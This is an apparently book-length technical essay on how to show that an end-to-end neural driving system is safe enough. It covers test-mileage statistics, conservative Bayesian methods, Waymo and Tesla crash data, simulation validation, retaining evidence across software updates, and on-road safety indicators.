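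The Safety Shell runs two or more complete driving channels and tests each channel's path against every channel's picture of the surroundings. For each path, it calculates the last moment at which emergency braking would still avoid an unreasonable risk. If the current path becomes dangerous, the system can switch to another channel that has a safe path and can continue the journey. It makes an emergency stop only when no channel has a safe path and that last moment is a few tenths of a second away. This delay gives a channel that has detected a non-existent object time to correct itself.

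Hanselaar and colleagues compared the Safety Shell with four other designs in simulation, at speeds from 29 to 90 km/h. They introduced ten kinds of failure, including missed pedestrians, wrong predictions and detections of objects that weren't there. The Safety Shell was at least as safe as the alternatives, and it kept automated driving available more of the time. However, the tests never made all three channels miss the same object, so the results only cover how well the switching works when at least one channel is right. If a monolithic network were one of the channels, the others could check its path, but it couldn't check theirs because it has no picture of the surroundings.

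Even a well-designed fallback may not work where the car needs it. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish the fallback capability a system is designed to have from what it can achieve in a particular scene. A plan to pull over fails if the hard shoulder is blocked, and sun glare can impair the fallback as well as the main driver. They want makers to trigger failures in each set of driving conditions and to report a cautious lower limit on the fallback's success rate, along with the number of trials. The value of $f$ in the fault tree should come from tests like these, in the conditions that make the checker reject paths, because a success rate from an empty test track in good weather would be too optimistic.

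## Measuring the failure rate of the whole system

A maker that can't show that its checker fails independently of the network has to measure the car as one unit. The fault tree then represents the learned driver with a single number, the probability that the car fails in a critical encounter, which the maker estimates by counting failures. Showing that the car meets a strict target this way requires a huge amount of driving. In much of the driving that companies have recorded, a person sat at the wheel and could have prevented a collision.

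### How much driving a target requires

For the running example, the rule of three requires 300,000 critical encounters without a failure, or 30 million hours of ordinary driving. At an average of 40 km/h, that is 1.2 billion km. Burton and colleagues (2026) give figures for a milder target, an average of at least 3.85 million km between collisions. To show this, a car has to drive 11.6 million km without a collision, again three times the target distance. The running example needs about 100 times as much driving because its target is about 100 times stricter.

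The best-known calculation of this kind is RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016). US traffic crashes then killed about 1.1 people per 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. RAND's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, puts the required distance at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. RAND concluded that the fleets of the time would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive that far, and that developers could not demonstrate safety through test driving alone.

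The lower end of that range is now within reach, since Waymo's cars had covered about 271 million miles without a driver by June 2026. But *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by someone who co-wrote a 1993 paper on the same problem, points out that RAND assumed the system and its pattern of use would not change. The inference depends on that assumption, which a growing fleet easily breaks. A company that adds cities and releases new software while it counts miles is combining results from different systems in different places.

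The rule of three also applies only to a test with no failures. A single failure raises the requirement from 300,000 encounters to about 474,000. A car only twice as good as its target would usually fail a test that allows no failures, as the modular car's camera would. To give that car a better than 80% chance of passing, the maker has to plan for 1.94 million encounters and accept up to 12 failures, which takes 194 million hours. A car ten times better than its target passes the 300,000-encounter test 74% of the time, so building a much better car may be the cheapest way to shorten the test.

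Evidence from before the test can also shorten it. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, covers RAND's model alongside conservative Bayesian inference. With this method, the analyst starts from a limited statement of belief and assumes the worst about everything it leaves open. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that the car fails in at most 1 of every million encounters. In the worst case, the other 10% of the belief belongs to failure rates just above the allowed 1 in 100,000, where a bad car is most likely to slip through. If $\theta$ is the initial confidence, $\varepsilon$ the rate it refers to, and $p^*$ the allowed rate, the confidence after $n$ encounters without a failure is

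$$C = \frac{\theta e^{-n\varepsilon}}{\theta e^{-n\varepsilon} + (1-\theta)e^{-np^*}}$$

Reaching 95% confidence takes about 83,000 encounters if the analyst starts at 90%, 233,000 if the analyst starts at 70%, and 327,000 if the analyst starts at 50%. The last figure is slightly more than the rule of three requires. The saving therefore depends on having a good reason for the initial confidence. Analyzing the components of a design with separate channels might supply one, and so reduce the amount of whole-system testing. The analyst has much less evidence to justify high initial confidence in a monolithic network.

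### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo has published the most useful crash statistics, because its cars drive with no one at the wheel. Through June 2026, it reports 92 million miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of fault and compares them with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in those areas.

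The first column of figures below comes from Waymo's reports, and the other columns are calculated from it. The intervals treat the human benchmark as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

| Outcome | Reported reduction | Waymo crashes | Human benchmark | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% (55 fewer) | 3 | 58 | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment | 82% (357 fewer) | about 78 | about 435 | 78% to 86% |
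| Any injury | 82% (841 fewer) | about 185 | about 1,026 | 79% to 84% |

Chance can't explain reductions of this size, but an unfair comparison group could exaggerate them. Waymo adjusts for the types of roads and neighbourhoods its cars drive through and publishes with outside researchers in peer-reviewed journals, according to a Reuters investigation in Carrier Management (2026). Waymo's earlier figures used human crash rates on surface streets only, excluding motorways. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, says a fair comparison must also allow for the drunk drivers, inexperienced drivers and cars more than 20 years old without modern safety features in the human average, since a robotaxi is new and well equipped. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance and that the most catastrophic crashes are rare.

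An average can also improve while one kind of accident becomes more common. Koopman imagines a country where self-driving cars cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing. The public would hardly call that safe, and a fault tree divided by situation would show the problem. Waymo's record is somewhat reassuring here, since Quartz reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

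Waymo's record is mainly useful to an analyst of a monolithic network as an example of the method. Waymo combines learned driving with conventional rules and maps, so its crash rate can't be transferred to a system without them. That rate also includes crashes that Waymo's cars could not have avoided, which the top event of the running example excludes. At 40 km/h, the record's 271 million miles equal about 10.9 million hours of driving, just over a third of the 30 million hours that the running example needs. Makers therefore have good reason to look for evidence that requires less driving.

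### Using milder crashes and near misses

Mild crashes happen more often than severe ones, so a team can measure their rate sooner and infer the severe rate from it. To do this, the team needs the ratio between the two, which makers usually have to take from human driving. Waymo's figures show that the human ratio can be wrong for a driverless car. Human drivers have about one serious-injury crash for every 18 injury crashes, while Waymo has had 3 in about 185, or roughly one in 62. The human ratio would have predicted ten or eleven serious crashes. If that prediction were right, 3 or fewer would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

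In this case the error was on the safe side. A different system might have very few minor crashes because it parks and follows other cars well, yet occasionally fail to detect a pedestrian while driving at full speed. Estimating its rate of severe crashes from its minor ones would then give a figure that is much too low. A maker can use the rate of minor crashes to detect that its system has become worse, but needs data on severe crashes to establish the ratio between the two for that system.

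Near misses are more frequent still. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate floods higher than any on record, extrapolates from them to collisions. For a pedestrian encounter, a suitable measure is the gap in seconds between the moment the pedestrian leaves the car's path and the moment the car reaches that spot. A gap of zero means a collision. The team sets a threshold, such as one second, and records how far each closer encounter falls short of it. If the threshold is strict enough, these shortfalls approximately follow a known family of curves, almost regardless of how ordinary gaps are distributed:

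$$P(\text{shortfall} > y) = \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical shortfall, and the shape $\xi$ sets how quickly larger shortfalls become rare. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. The probability of a collision is the probability that the gap falls below the threshold times the probability that the shortfall reaches the full second.

Suppose the running example's car drives for 2 million hours, a fifteenth of the full test, and has 20,000 critical encounters. In 200 of them, or 1%, the gap is under a second. The best-fitting curve has a scale of 0.145 seconds and a shape of 0, which gives a near miss a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a collision. The car then fails in 1 of every 100,000 encounters, which equals its budget.

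The estimate is very uncertain. With 200 near misses, the shape has a standard error of about 0.07, so values of 0.1 and −0.1 are also compatible with the data. The failure probability is about 5 in 100,000 at 0.1 and about 8 in 100 million at −0.1, which is more than 600 times lower. The maker can't tell from this test whether the car misses its target by a factor of five or beats it by a factor of 100.

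More data would narrow the range, but the method also assumes that collisions are near misses that went slightly further. This is reasonable when a car responds to pedestrians but sometimes brakes a little late. It fails when the network doesn't respond to a pedestrian at all, because the car can go from comfortable gaps to a collision without any near misses in between. If this happened once in 100,000 encounters, the team would have an 82% chance of never seeing it in 20,000, in which case the fitted curve would not account for it. Extreme value theory is therefore better suited to timing errors than to missed objects, which are the greater worry in a system without an object list.

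### Staging encounters

A maker can stage 300,000 encounters with a dummy pedestrian in 25,000 hours on a test track, at one crossing every five minutes. That is enough if the car fails as often with a dummy as with a real pedestrian in the same situation. If dummies are easier to see and the car fails with them only half as often, the maker needs 600,000 encounters.

Repetition is a further problem. A network that recognises a dummy in one run will probably recognise it in the next, so the second run adds little information. If a team runs each of 1,000 setups 300 times and the results within a setup have a correlation of only 0.05, the usual correction is

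$$\frac{300{,}000}{1+(300-1)\times 0.05} \approx 18{,}800$$

The 300,000 runs then provide as much evidence as about 18,800 independent ones. More setups with fewer runs each would give much better evidence for the same track time.

The definition of a test matters even more. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety studies for European regulators, reports more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six cities without a safety-critical event. By the rule of three, the failure probability would be below about 1.3 in 100,000, close to the running example's limit. But a test was any interaction with a traffic light, roundabout, crosswalk or similar feature, whether or not anyone was in danger. If 1 test in 100 involved a pedestrian whom the car had to avoid, there were about 2,300 critical encounters, and the upper limit on the failure probability in those encounters is about 1.3 in 1,000.

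### Simulating what the cameras see

A simulator can run millions of encounters, including ones too dangerous to stage. To test a modular planner, it only has to produce object lists. Fifty objects with ten numbers each, updated 36 times a second, come to 18,000 numbers a second. An end-to-end network takes in raw sensor data, so for a car with eight 5-megapixel cameras running at 36 frames a second, the simulator has to produce over 1.4 billion pixels a second.

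Knowing what the simulator has to reproduce is a bigger difficulty than the amount of data. Engineers define what a pedestrian's position and speed mean in an object list, so they know what the simulator has to get right. Nobody knows which details of an image affect a monolithic network. It may react to glare from a wet road or blur at the edge of a particular lens's image, and a simulator that leaves these out could hide failures or create new ones. BMW could simulate 100,000 encounters by drawing from measured detection distances, but a monolithic network has no such distances to measure.

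Replaying recorded video avoids artificial images but works only while the car follows the recorded path. If the network brakes earlier or steers further left than the original driver, the cameras should show a view that nobody recorded. Holtz and colleagues' planners looked alike on recorded data but drove very differently in closed loop, a difference that replay can miss.

Developers can create the missing views in several ways. A graphics engine such as CARLA's can show any scene from any angle, but its surfaces and lighting look artificial. Software can also reconstruct a real street in three dimensions from recordings and render it from a new position. These images look more realistic near the original path but get worse further away, and a car about to crash has often left the path the human driver took. Generative models such as Wayve's GAIA-2 can generate whole scenes, but they can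 have the same gaps as their training data. If a maker trains the simulator and the driving system on the same recordings, the simulator may leave out the same unusual pedestrians that the driving system never saw in training.

Since the images matter only through their effect on driving, the best check is to recreate real encounters in the simulator and compare what the car does. Comparing ordinary drives says little about failures that occur once in 100,000 encounters. A better approach is to collect real failures, perhaps from staged encounters in difficult conditions, and see how many of them the simulator reproduces. If it reproduces a fraction $s$, then

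$$p_{\text{real}} \le \frac{p_{\text{simulated}}}{s}$$

Suppose the simulator reproduces 27 of 30 real failures. Then $s$ is at least about 76% with 95% confidence, so the real failure rate is at most about 1.3 times the simulated one. Thirty real failures are therefore enough to let the team use millions of simulated encounters, provided those failures have roughly the same mix of causes as failures on the road. If the simulator can't reproduce low sun and none of the 30 failures involved it, the team will get a reassuring value of $s$ and miss the problem.

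This requires more than a general measure of realism, such as the divergence between simulated and real results that Carlson calculates. Two sets of results can be very similar overall and still differ in the rare cases that determine whether the car meets its target.

### Tesla's figures and the Reuters examinations

Tesla has by far the larger body of data, with over 6.5 billion miles driven by customers using Full Self-Driving (FSD), and its system is the closest to a monolithic network. A driver must supervise FSD at all times. For much of 2025, Tesla's executives said that a car using FSD was ten times safer than a human driver.

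Reuters examined that claim in May 2026 with the help of 11 traffic-safety researchers. Tesla had counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but had compared them with all US crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of them much less severe. In an analysis for Reuters, Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan counted only airbag crashes for both groups, and Tesla's advantage fell from ten times to about three times.

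Even the threefold difference doesn't measure the software, as Benedetti stressed. Teslas are 4.1 years old on average and US vehicles 12.8, so most of the comparison cars lack recent safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Tesla counted a crash only if the system was on at some point in the five seconds before it, while US reporting rules use 30 seconds. Some of the figures included Autopilot, an older system for motorways, where crashes are rarer. Tesla has since removed Autopilot from the calculation and now claims a sevenfold advantage, but Carrier Management reports that the crash definitions still don't match. In June, US senators raised the issue with the road safety regulator in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026).

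The studies for European regulators use a better comparison group. Tesla compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, on the same class of road in North America, which largely answers the objections about the age and equipment of the cars. It reports 69% fewer major collisions with FSD on arterial roads, 50% fewer on urban collector roads and 40% fewer on local roads.

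Tesla's comparison doesn't account for the driver's choice of when to switch FSD on. Tesla acknowledges that its studies don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that they show associations, not causal effects. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that cars on urban collector roads crash 10 times per million miles in difficult conditions and once per million miles in easy ones, whether a person or FSD is driving. If difficult conditions make up 20% of manual miles but only 5% of FSD miles, the manual rate is 2.8 crashes per million miles and the FSD rate is 1.45. FSD would then appear to prevent 48% of crashes even though it prevented none. This is close to the 50% that Tesla reports for such roads, but the example doesn't show that selection on this scale took place.

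Reuters's second examination, *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (Claims Journal, October 2026), covered the European evidence. Seven traffic-safety researchers reviewed Tesla's methods. The European study compared cars driven by Tesla's own professional drivers with cars driven by ordinary owners, and the researchers found the professionals had driven too few miles to establish a crash rate. All seven said the study provided no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

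Tesla reports 793,000 miles (about 1.28 million km) in eight European countries with no collision due to FSD's performance. By the rule of three, this shows only, with 95% confidence, that such collisions occur less than once in 264,000 miles. Tesla's total is a ninth of the distance in Burton and colleagues' example. At 40 km/h, the running example would need more than 900 times as much driving as Tesla reports.

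Tesla had too few miles to compare crashes, so it compared driving behaviour, including hard acceleration and braking, cornering, honking, indicator use and activations of automatic emergency braking. The researchers told Reuters that honking and indicator use are poor signs of crash danger, and that hard braking is a better one, although its relation to crash rates isn't well established. Hard braking can also miss a learned driver's failures, because a network that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't brake at all. If the emergency braking relies on the same cameras, it may not activate either, in which case the statistics would omit the encounter.

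Tesla has also released results from European customers. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 4.1 times fewer crashes over 102 million km. This sample is about 80 times as large as the one from the professional drivers and comes from ordinary customers, so the objections about small numbers and trained drivers are much weaker, but the cars still had someone supervising them.

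### Why supervised driving can't supply the network's failure rate

A supervising driver does the job of a checker and fallback. If the network fails with probability $d$ in a critical encounter, and the driver fails to prevent the collision with probability $h$ when that happens, the crash statistics show only the product:

$$P(\text{collision}) = d \times h$$

Suppose the running example's network fails in 1 of every 1,000 encounters and an attentive driver prevents 99 of every 100 resulting collisions. The car then collides in 1 of every 100,000 encounters and just meets its target. Without the driver, the same software would cause a collision every 100,000 hours instead of every 10 million. More supervised driving would measure the combined collision rate more precisely, but it would not show how often the network fails or how often the driver prevents a collision.

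This is particularly frustrating because Tesla's customers drove almost as many hours as the running example requires. In 2025, they drove about 706 million miles with FSD on non-highway roads in North America, which takes about 28 million hours at 40 km/h.

Two former Tesla employees told Reuters they had seen clips of drivers taking over at the last second after FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. Each of these is a failure in a fault tree of the network, even though the crash statistics count it as safe driving. Tesla attributes its low collision rates to the combination of software, driver monitoring and driver education, and says that judging the system by its manoeuvres alone would be "a fundamental mischaracterization of its safety design". That is a fair defence of a supervised product, but it also means that the rates can't support a claim about the car without its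 driver.

An analyst also cannot estimate $h$ once and divide by it. Professional test drivers know where the system tends to fail and will probably catch more of its errors than a tired owner. Drivers may also watch less closely as the network improves, so $h$ could rise as $d$ falls. Owners tend to switch the system off where it feels unsafe, which removes some of the hardest encounters from the data.

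Counting takeovers as well as crashes gives an upper limit on $d$, but usually a loose one, since drivers often take over when the car would have coped. If they intervene in 1 of every 50 critical encounters, the limit is 2%, which is 2,000 times the running example's budget. To separate necessary takeovers from the rest, the team has to work out what would have happened if the driver hadn't intervened. The recording isn't enough, because after the takeover it shows the road from the driver's path. The team needs a simulator that can produce the camera images from the path the network would have taken and simulate the pedestrian's reaction believably. Takeover data can therefore be good evidence about the network, provided the maker has already validated its sensor simulation.

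### Showing that the test resembles the road

Driving without a supervisor still measures the failure rate only under the test conditions. Burton and colleagues therefore argue that statistics on the whole system need a causal model of the environment, which describes the conditions that lead to failure and how they influence each other. Without such a model, the maker cannot show that the 11.6 million km in their example represent later driving.

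No test can match the road in every respect, so the maker has to decide which conditions matter, such as the height of the sun but probably not the colour of parked cars. The tests also need to match how often the important conditions occur together, because some are harmful mainly in combination. Suppose the sun is low in 5% of critical encounters and the road is wet in 10%, and both occur together in 2% because showers often clear in the evening in the district where the cars will drive. A maker that treats the two conditions as unrelated would stage them together in only 0.5% of its tests.

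Suppose the network fails in 500 of every million encounters that combine low sun with a wet road, and in 2 of every million others. The estimated rate from the test is about 4.5 failures per million, well within the budget of 10, but the rate on the real road is about 12. The test included the right amount of low sun and the right amount of rain, but too few encounters that combined them. A causal model would have included the evening showers as a common cause of both, much as Gansch and colleagues' networks link weather and light.

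*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* proposes a formal version of such a model. The model combines fixed constraints, probabilities and causal links in a form that both people and machines can check, and defines the circumstances in which a system can operate safely. The approach isn't specific to cars.

Burton and colleagues' argument is strongest for staged and simulated tests, where somebody chooses every condition. It is weaker for a fleet that gathers its evidence by driving in the same streets and seasons in which it will later operate. The fleet's sample includes the evening showers whether or not anyone has thought of them, just as pollsters don't need a theory of voting if they choose respondents at random. The sample also includes conditions that no engineer would list and a causal model could easily omit, which matters because the network may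 have learned shortcuts nobody knows about.

However, few makers can rely on sampling alone. They cannot accumulate the running example's 30 million hours without track tests or simulation, and any expansion to a new city changes the mix of conditions. The maker then has to explain why the old results still apply, which requires identifying what causes the car to fail. The analysis of a monolithic network therefore has to include causes again, but these are conditions on the road, which engineers can observe and count without examining the network's internals.

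## Deciding what evidence survives a software update

Every measurement of the whole car describes the software version that drove during the test. After retraining the network, the maker has to decide how much of that evidence still applies, which is much harder when a single network drives the car than when the software is modular.

### Why retraining can change behaviour anywhere

If the maker of the modular car rewrites the planner, the camera and radar results, from 3,000 encounters each, still hold because neither the sensors nor the perception module has changed. The maker reruns the planner's 600,000 encounters on object lists and puts the new figure in the old tree. It also has to check that the new planner doesn't take the sensors into situations that the earlier tests left out. A car that passes closer to parked vans, for instance, gives its camera less time to detect someone stepping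 out.

To decide what evidence survives an update, engineers use change impact analysis. They trace which requirements and tests a change could affect, and repeat only those tests. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes this analysis in its safety framework and uses Wayve's end-to-end system as its case study. In conventional software, engineers can trace dependencies from the altered code, but in a single network every behaviour depends on shared weights, and retraining can adjust all of them. Adding recordings of school buses to the training data may change how the car responds to a pedestrian at night, and engineers have no dependency diagram to show that they should test for this.

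The maker of a modular end-to-end system can freeze the perception part and retrain only the planner. The perception scores then stay valid. But Holtz and colleagues' planners drove very differently when using the same frozen grid, so the results for the whole car don't carry over to the new planner.

An update can also improve average performance while breaking cases that used to work. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In a toy example from *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025), two updates have the same net effect on accuracy, but one breaks 1 case in 10 and the other breaks 3. Suppose that, in the same million encounters, a car's old version fails in 10 and its new version fails in 8. The update may have repaired two failures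 and caused none, or it may have repaired all ten and caused eight new ones. In the second case, the old version's record doesn't show where the new version fails.

### A release every 60 days

Suppose the running example's maker has 100,000 cars on the road, each driving for an hour a day. The fleet gathers the required 30 million hours in 300 days. If the maker releases a new version every 60 days, each version gathers only 6 million hours. Even if none of those hours includes a collision, the maker can conclude only that the rate is below 5 in 10 million hours, five times the target. A fleet of 500,000 cars would complete the test in 60 days, but the tested version would then be due for replacement.

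A total of 30 million hours without a collision across five versions would establish only that their average collision rate meets the target. The latest version could still have a rate of 5 in 10 million hours if the other four were nearly perfect.

The public bears the risk, including pedestrians who, unlike the owners, did not choose to use the system. A car that exactly meets its target will hit three pedestrians, on average, in 30 million hours. A version ten times worse will hit about six in its 60 days of service.

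### Koopman's objection to carrying data over

Replacing a modular system with an end-to-end one is about as large as a software update can get. Koopman told junkoyoshidaparis that a Waymo robotaxi rebuilt in this way would be "a completely different vehicle", and that saying its safety data carries over would be "a really suspect claim". Waymo has not confirmed any such switch. Koopman has also written that every software update, equipment change or expansion to a new area can make past data less predictive. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts tests as support for a reliability claim only if they used the same software version, and it requires some road testing of each version.

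The objection is convincing for a change of architecture, because there is no reason to expect the two systems to fail in the same situations. It is less clear that it applies to routine retraining, because a network that starts from the old weights and is trained mostly on the old data will probably behave as before in nearly every encounter. But the running example allows only 1 failure in 100,000 encounters. If the update turns a success into a failure in 1 of every 10,000, these new failures alone occur at ten times the allowed rate.

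### Regression suites and silent testing

A regression suite is a set of test encounters that every new version has to pass. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed testing experts at nine companies in six countries. *In the Driver's Seat*, their paper, describes how logs, interventions and failures from the road supply new tests. The experts knew of no established way to decide when the tested scenarios are comprehensive enough. One warned that a network can behave differently after engineers convert and compress it for the car's computer, so the suite has to run on the converted version.

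If developers train the new version on the failures in the suite, a pass shows that the repairs worked on those examples but gives little evidence about what else changed. The maker therefore needs a second set of encounters that the developers never see, drawn at random from the mix on the road. Passing 300,000 of these would amount to a complete new test. Finishing them on a test track within 60 days would take 18 setups running day and night, so most makers would need a validated simulator. The validation may need repeating, because the new network may react to image details that didn't affect the old one.

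In silent testing, the new version runs in customers' cars alongside the old one. It receives the same sensor data and plans its own paths, but the old version drives, so nobody is exposed to the new version's mistakes. However, it is hard to tell whether a path the car never drove would have been safe.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same difficulty for a monitor that can intervene in the driving. The difficulty also arises with driver takeovers. In a silent test, the recorded outcome applies to both versions where their paths agree, and the team has to simulate the encounters where the paths differ. The fleet meets 60,000 critical encounters in 60 days. If the versions agree in 98% of them, the team has to simulate the other 1,200.

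The team should simulate a sample of the small disagreements between the old and new versions as well as the largest ones, because a small shift towards the kerb may matter more than a large one on an empty road. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) gives another reason for caution about relying on size, although it concerns language models. It examined whether signals that take little compute, such as how far an update shifts the model's output, could flag negative flips, and found none that did so universally.

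Even agreement is only approximate evidence, for the same reason that replayed video is. Silent testing also takes as long as ordinary driving, and if the new version is safer, the delay keeps the less safe one in use for longer.

### Releasing the new version in stages

*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes "gray release", in which a new version first goes to a limited fleet or region. The maker monitors its safety metrics, expands in phases, and goes back to the old version if something goes wrong. Waymo does something similar. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company decides how quickly to roll out each release, how many miles the fleet may drive with it, and how to divide those miles between cities. A single event has been enough to block or restrict a deployment.

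Suppose an update makes the running example's car fail in 1 of every 1,000 critical encounters, 100 times the limit. If all 100,000 cars receive the update, they have about one collision a day. If the maker then takes a week after the first collision to identify the cause and withdraw the update, about seven more follow. If only 1,000 cars receive it, they have about one collision every 100 days, and the same delay adds 0.07 collisions on average. Updating 1,000 cars first therefore prevents most of the later collisions, though not the first one if the maker waits for a collision to reveal the fault.

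A small first stage can't show that the update is safe. In ten days, 1,000 cars meet 100 critical encounters, and this update has a 90% chance of getting through them without a failure. Salako and Muhammad mention a formal version of staged release called "confidence bootstrapping", in which safe driving so far supports a prediction only for a limited period ahead. The maker can expand the fleet as the prediction improves.

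### Giving earlier versions limited weight

Conservative Bayesian inference can shorten the test of a single software version, and it can also use evidence from the previous version. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a form of the method that does this. Its key assumption is a stated confidence, $\phi$, that the new version is no worse than the old one.

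In one example, the aim is 95% confidence that a car's fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The assessor starts out 90% sure that the old software version is 100 times safer than human drivers. That version then drives 69 million miles without a fatality, which is enough to meet the aim. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs no further driving. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million fatality-free miles, and if the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

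The same method works for the running example. Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers of encounters that the old and new versions have completed without a failure. As before, $\theta$ is the initial confidence that the old version's failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and $p^*$ is the allowed rate. The confidence that the new version meets the limit is then at least about

$$C = \frac{(\theta+\phi-1)\,e^{-(n_A+n_B)\varepsilon}}{(\theta+\phi-1)\,e^{-(n_A+n_B)\varepsilon} + (1-\theta)\,e^{-(n_A+n_B)p^*} + (1-\phi)\,e^{-n_B p^*}}$$

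The numerator represents the case where both versions are very good. The middle term of the denominator represents the case where both just miss the limit. Clean driving by either version makes this case less likely. The last term represents the case where the old version was nearly perfect and the update made it worse. This term doesn't contain $n_A$, so only clean driving by the new version can reduce it.

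Suppose the old version has completed 300,000 encounters without a failure, and the assessor was initially 90% sure that it failed in at most 1 of every million. The table shows how many encounters the new version must complete without a failure for 95% confidence.

| Confidence that the update is no worse | Clean encounters needed | Days for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 56,000 | 56 |
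| 90% | 135,000 | 135 |
| 80% | 224,000 | 224 |

With a release every 60 days, the method therefore works only if the assessor can justify about 95% confidence in each update. An assessor who could justify 90% confidence in the new version's safety without referring to the old version would need only 83,000 encounters, because this is stronger evidence than the same confidence in a comparison between the two.

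Strangely, the method can also give less confidence in the new version when the old version has a longer clean record. At 95% confidence in the update and before any new driving, the 300,000 old encounters give 92% confidence in the new version. Ten times as many would reduce this to 46%. Such a long clean record suggests that the old version was nearly perfect, and in the worst case the assumptions allow, if the old version was nearly perfect, the update made it worse.

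Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle*, remove this effect with the stronger assumption that the new version is no worse than the old with probability $\phi$, whatever the old version's true failure rate. Under this assumption, more clean driving by the old version always helps, but without any driving by the new version, the confidence this evidence can guarantee never exceeds $\phi$.

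Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give adding an independent safety monitor as an example of a change that meets the stronger assumption. If the monitor rarely stops the car needlessly, it is reasonable to assume that the new system fails only in situations where the old one also failed. Retraining offers no such guarantee because it can cause negative flips, which are failures the old version didn't have. They also point out that a change meant to improve performance may not improve safety.

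### How often updates fail

An assessor could base $\phi$ on the maker's history. If none of 20 earlier updates made the car worse, the formula that BMW uses gives a 1 in 22 chance that the next one will, or a confidence of just over 95% that it won't. But at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, confirming that none of the 20 made the car worse takes as much data as the test that the method is supposed to shorten. One of the method's developers acknowledges in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that strong claims remain hard to prove even with these refinements.

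Outsiders have even less evidence, since companies seldom publish comparable results. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told junkoyoshidaparis about a "rash of video" of Waymo cars turning into oncoming traffic, which Cummings said had never happened before. Cummings suspected that Waymo was trying out end-to-end learning. This is a hypothesis, and the failure rate of either software version can't be calculated from the videos.

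Waymo's trouble with school buses is better documented, although it concerns a failed repair and doesn't show that an update made the driving worse. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus moved off again while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The recall updated the software of 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator.

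Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Waymo said it believed its recent fixes for the school bus problem were sufficient, and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. A few months later, Koopman used the case in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* to argue that retraining on a rare situation may not fix it. Koopman cites a news report that a school district had tried unsuccessfully to help train the cars. Koopman speculates that end-to-end learning makes unwanted behavior harder to remove, but says the cause is still unclear.

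After a repair, the cautious approach is to keep counting the old failure in the fault tree until tests of the new version show that it no longer occurs. Otherwise a manufacturer could remove every collision from its record by releasing an update.

### Monitoring the cars on the road

Monitoring can show that a maker was wrong to carry evidence over. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) explains how to choose what to monitor under a US standard for autonomous products. A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the maker has to revise the argument. Smooth cornering isn't normally such an indicator, because a car can corner roughly without crashing more often.

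A camera that misses 1% of pedestrians can't be judged acceptable until someone works out how many misses the rest of the car can tolerate. Nobody can derive such a limit from the collision target for a network's auxiliary detection output, so that output's miss rate can't be used as an indicator. Several other indicators remain available.

| Indicator | Can the maker use it for a monolithic network? |
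|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed by perception | Only for a checker with its own perception |
| Paths that the checker rejects | Yes, if the car has a checker |
| Paths that the network delivers late | Yes |
| Near misses per critical encounter | Yes, with separate analysis of the recordings |
| Critical encounters per hour in each situation | Yes, with separate analysis of the recordings |
| Traffic violations, such as passing a stopped school bus | Yes, with separate analysis of the recordings |
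| Collisions per million hours | Yes, but slowly |

The separate analysis is necessary because a pedestrian the network ignored leaves no trace in its planned path. The maker can run a larger perception program on the stored recordings or have people review them. The program doesn't have to run in real time, and it can use images from after the encounter. The maker therefore still needs perception whose errors it can measure, but only to evaluate the driving.

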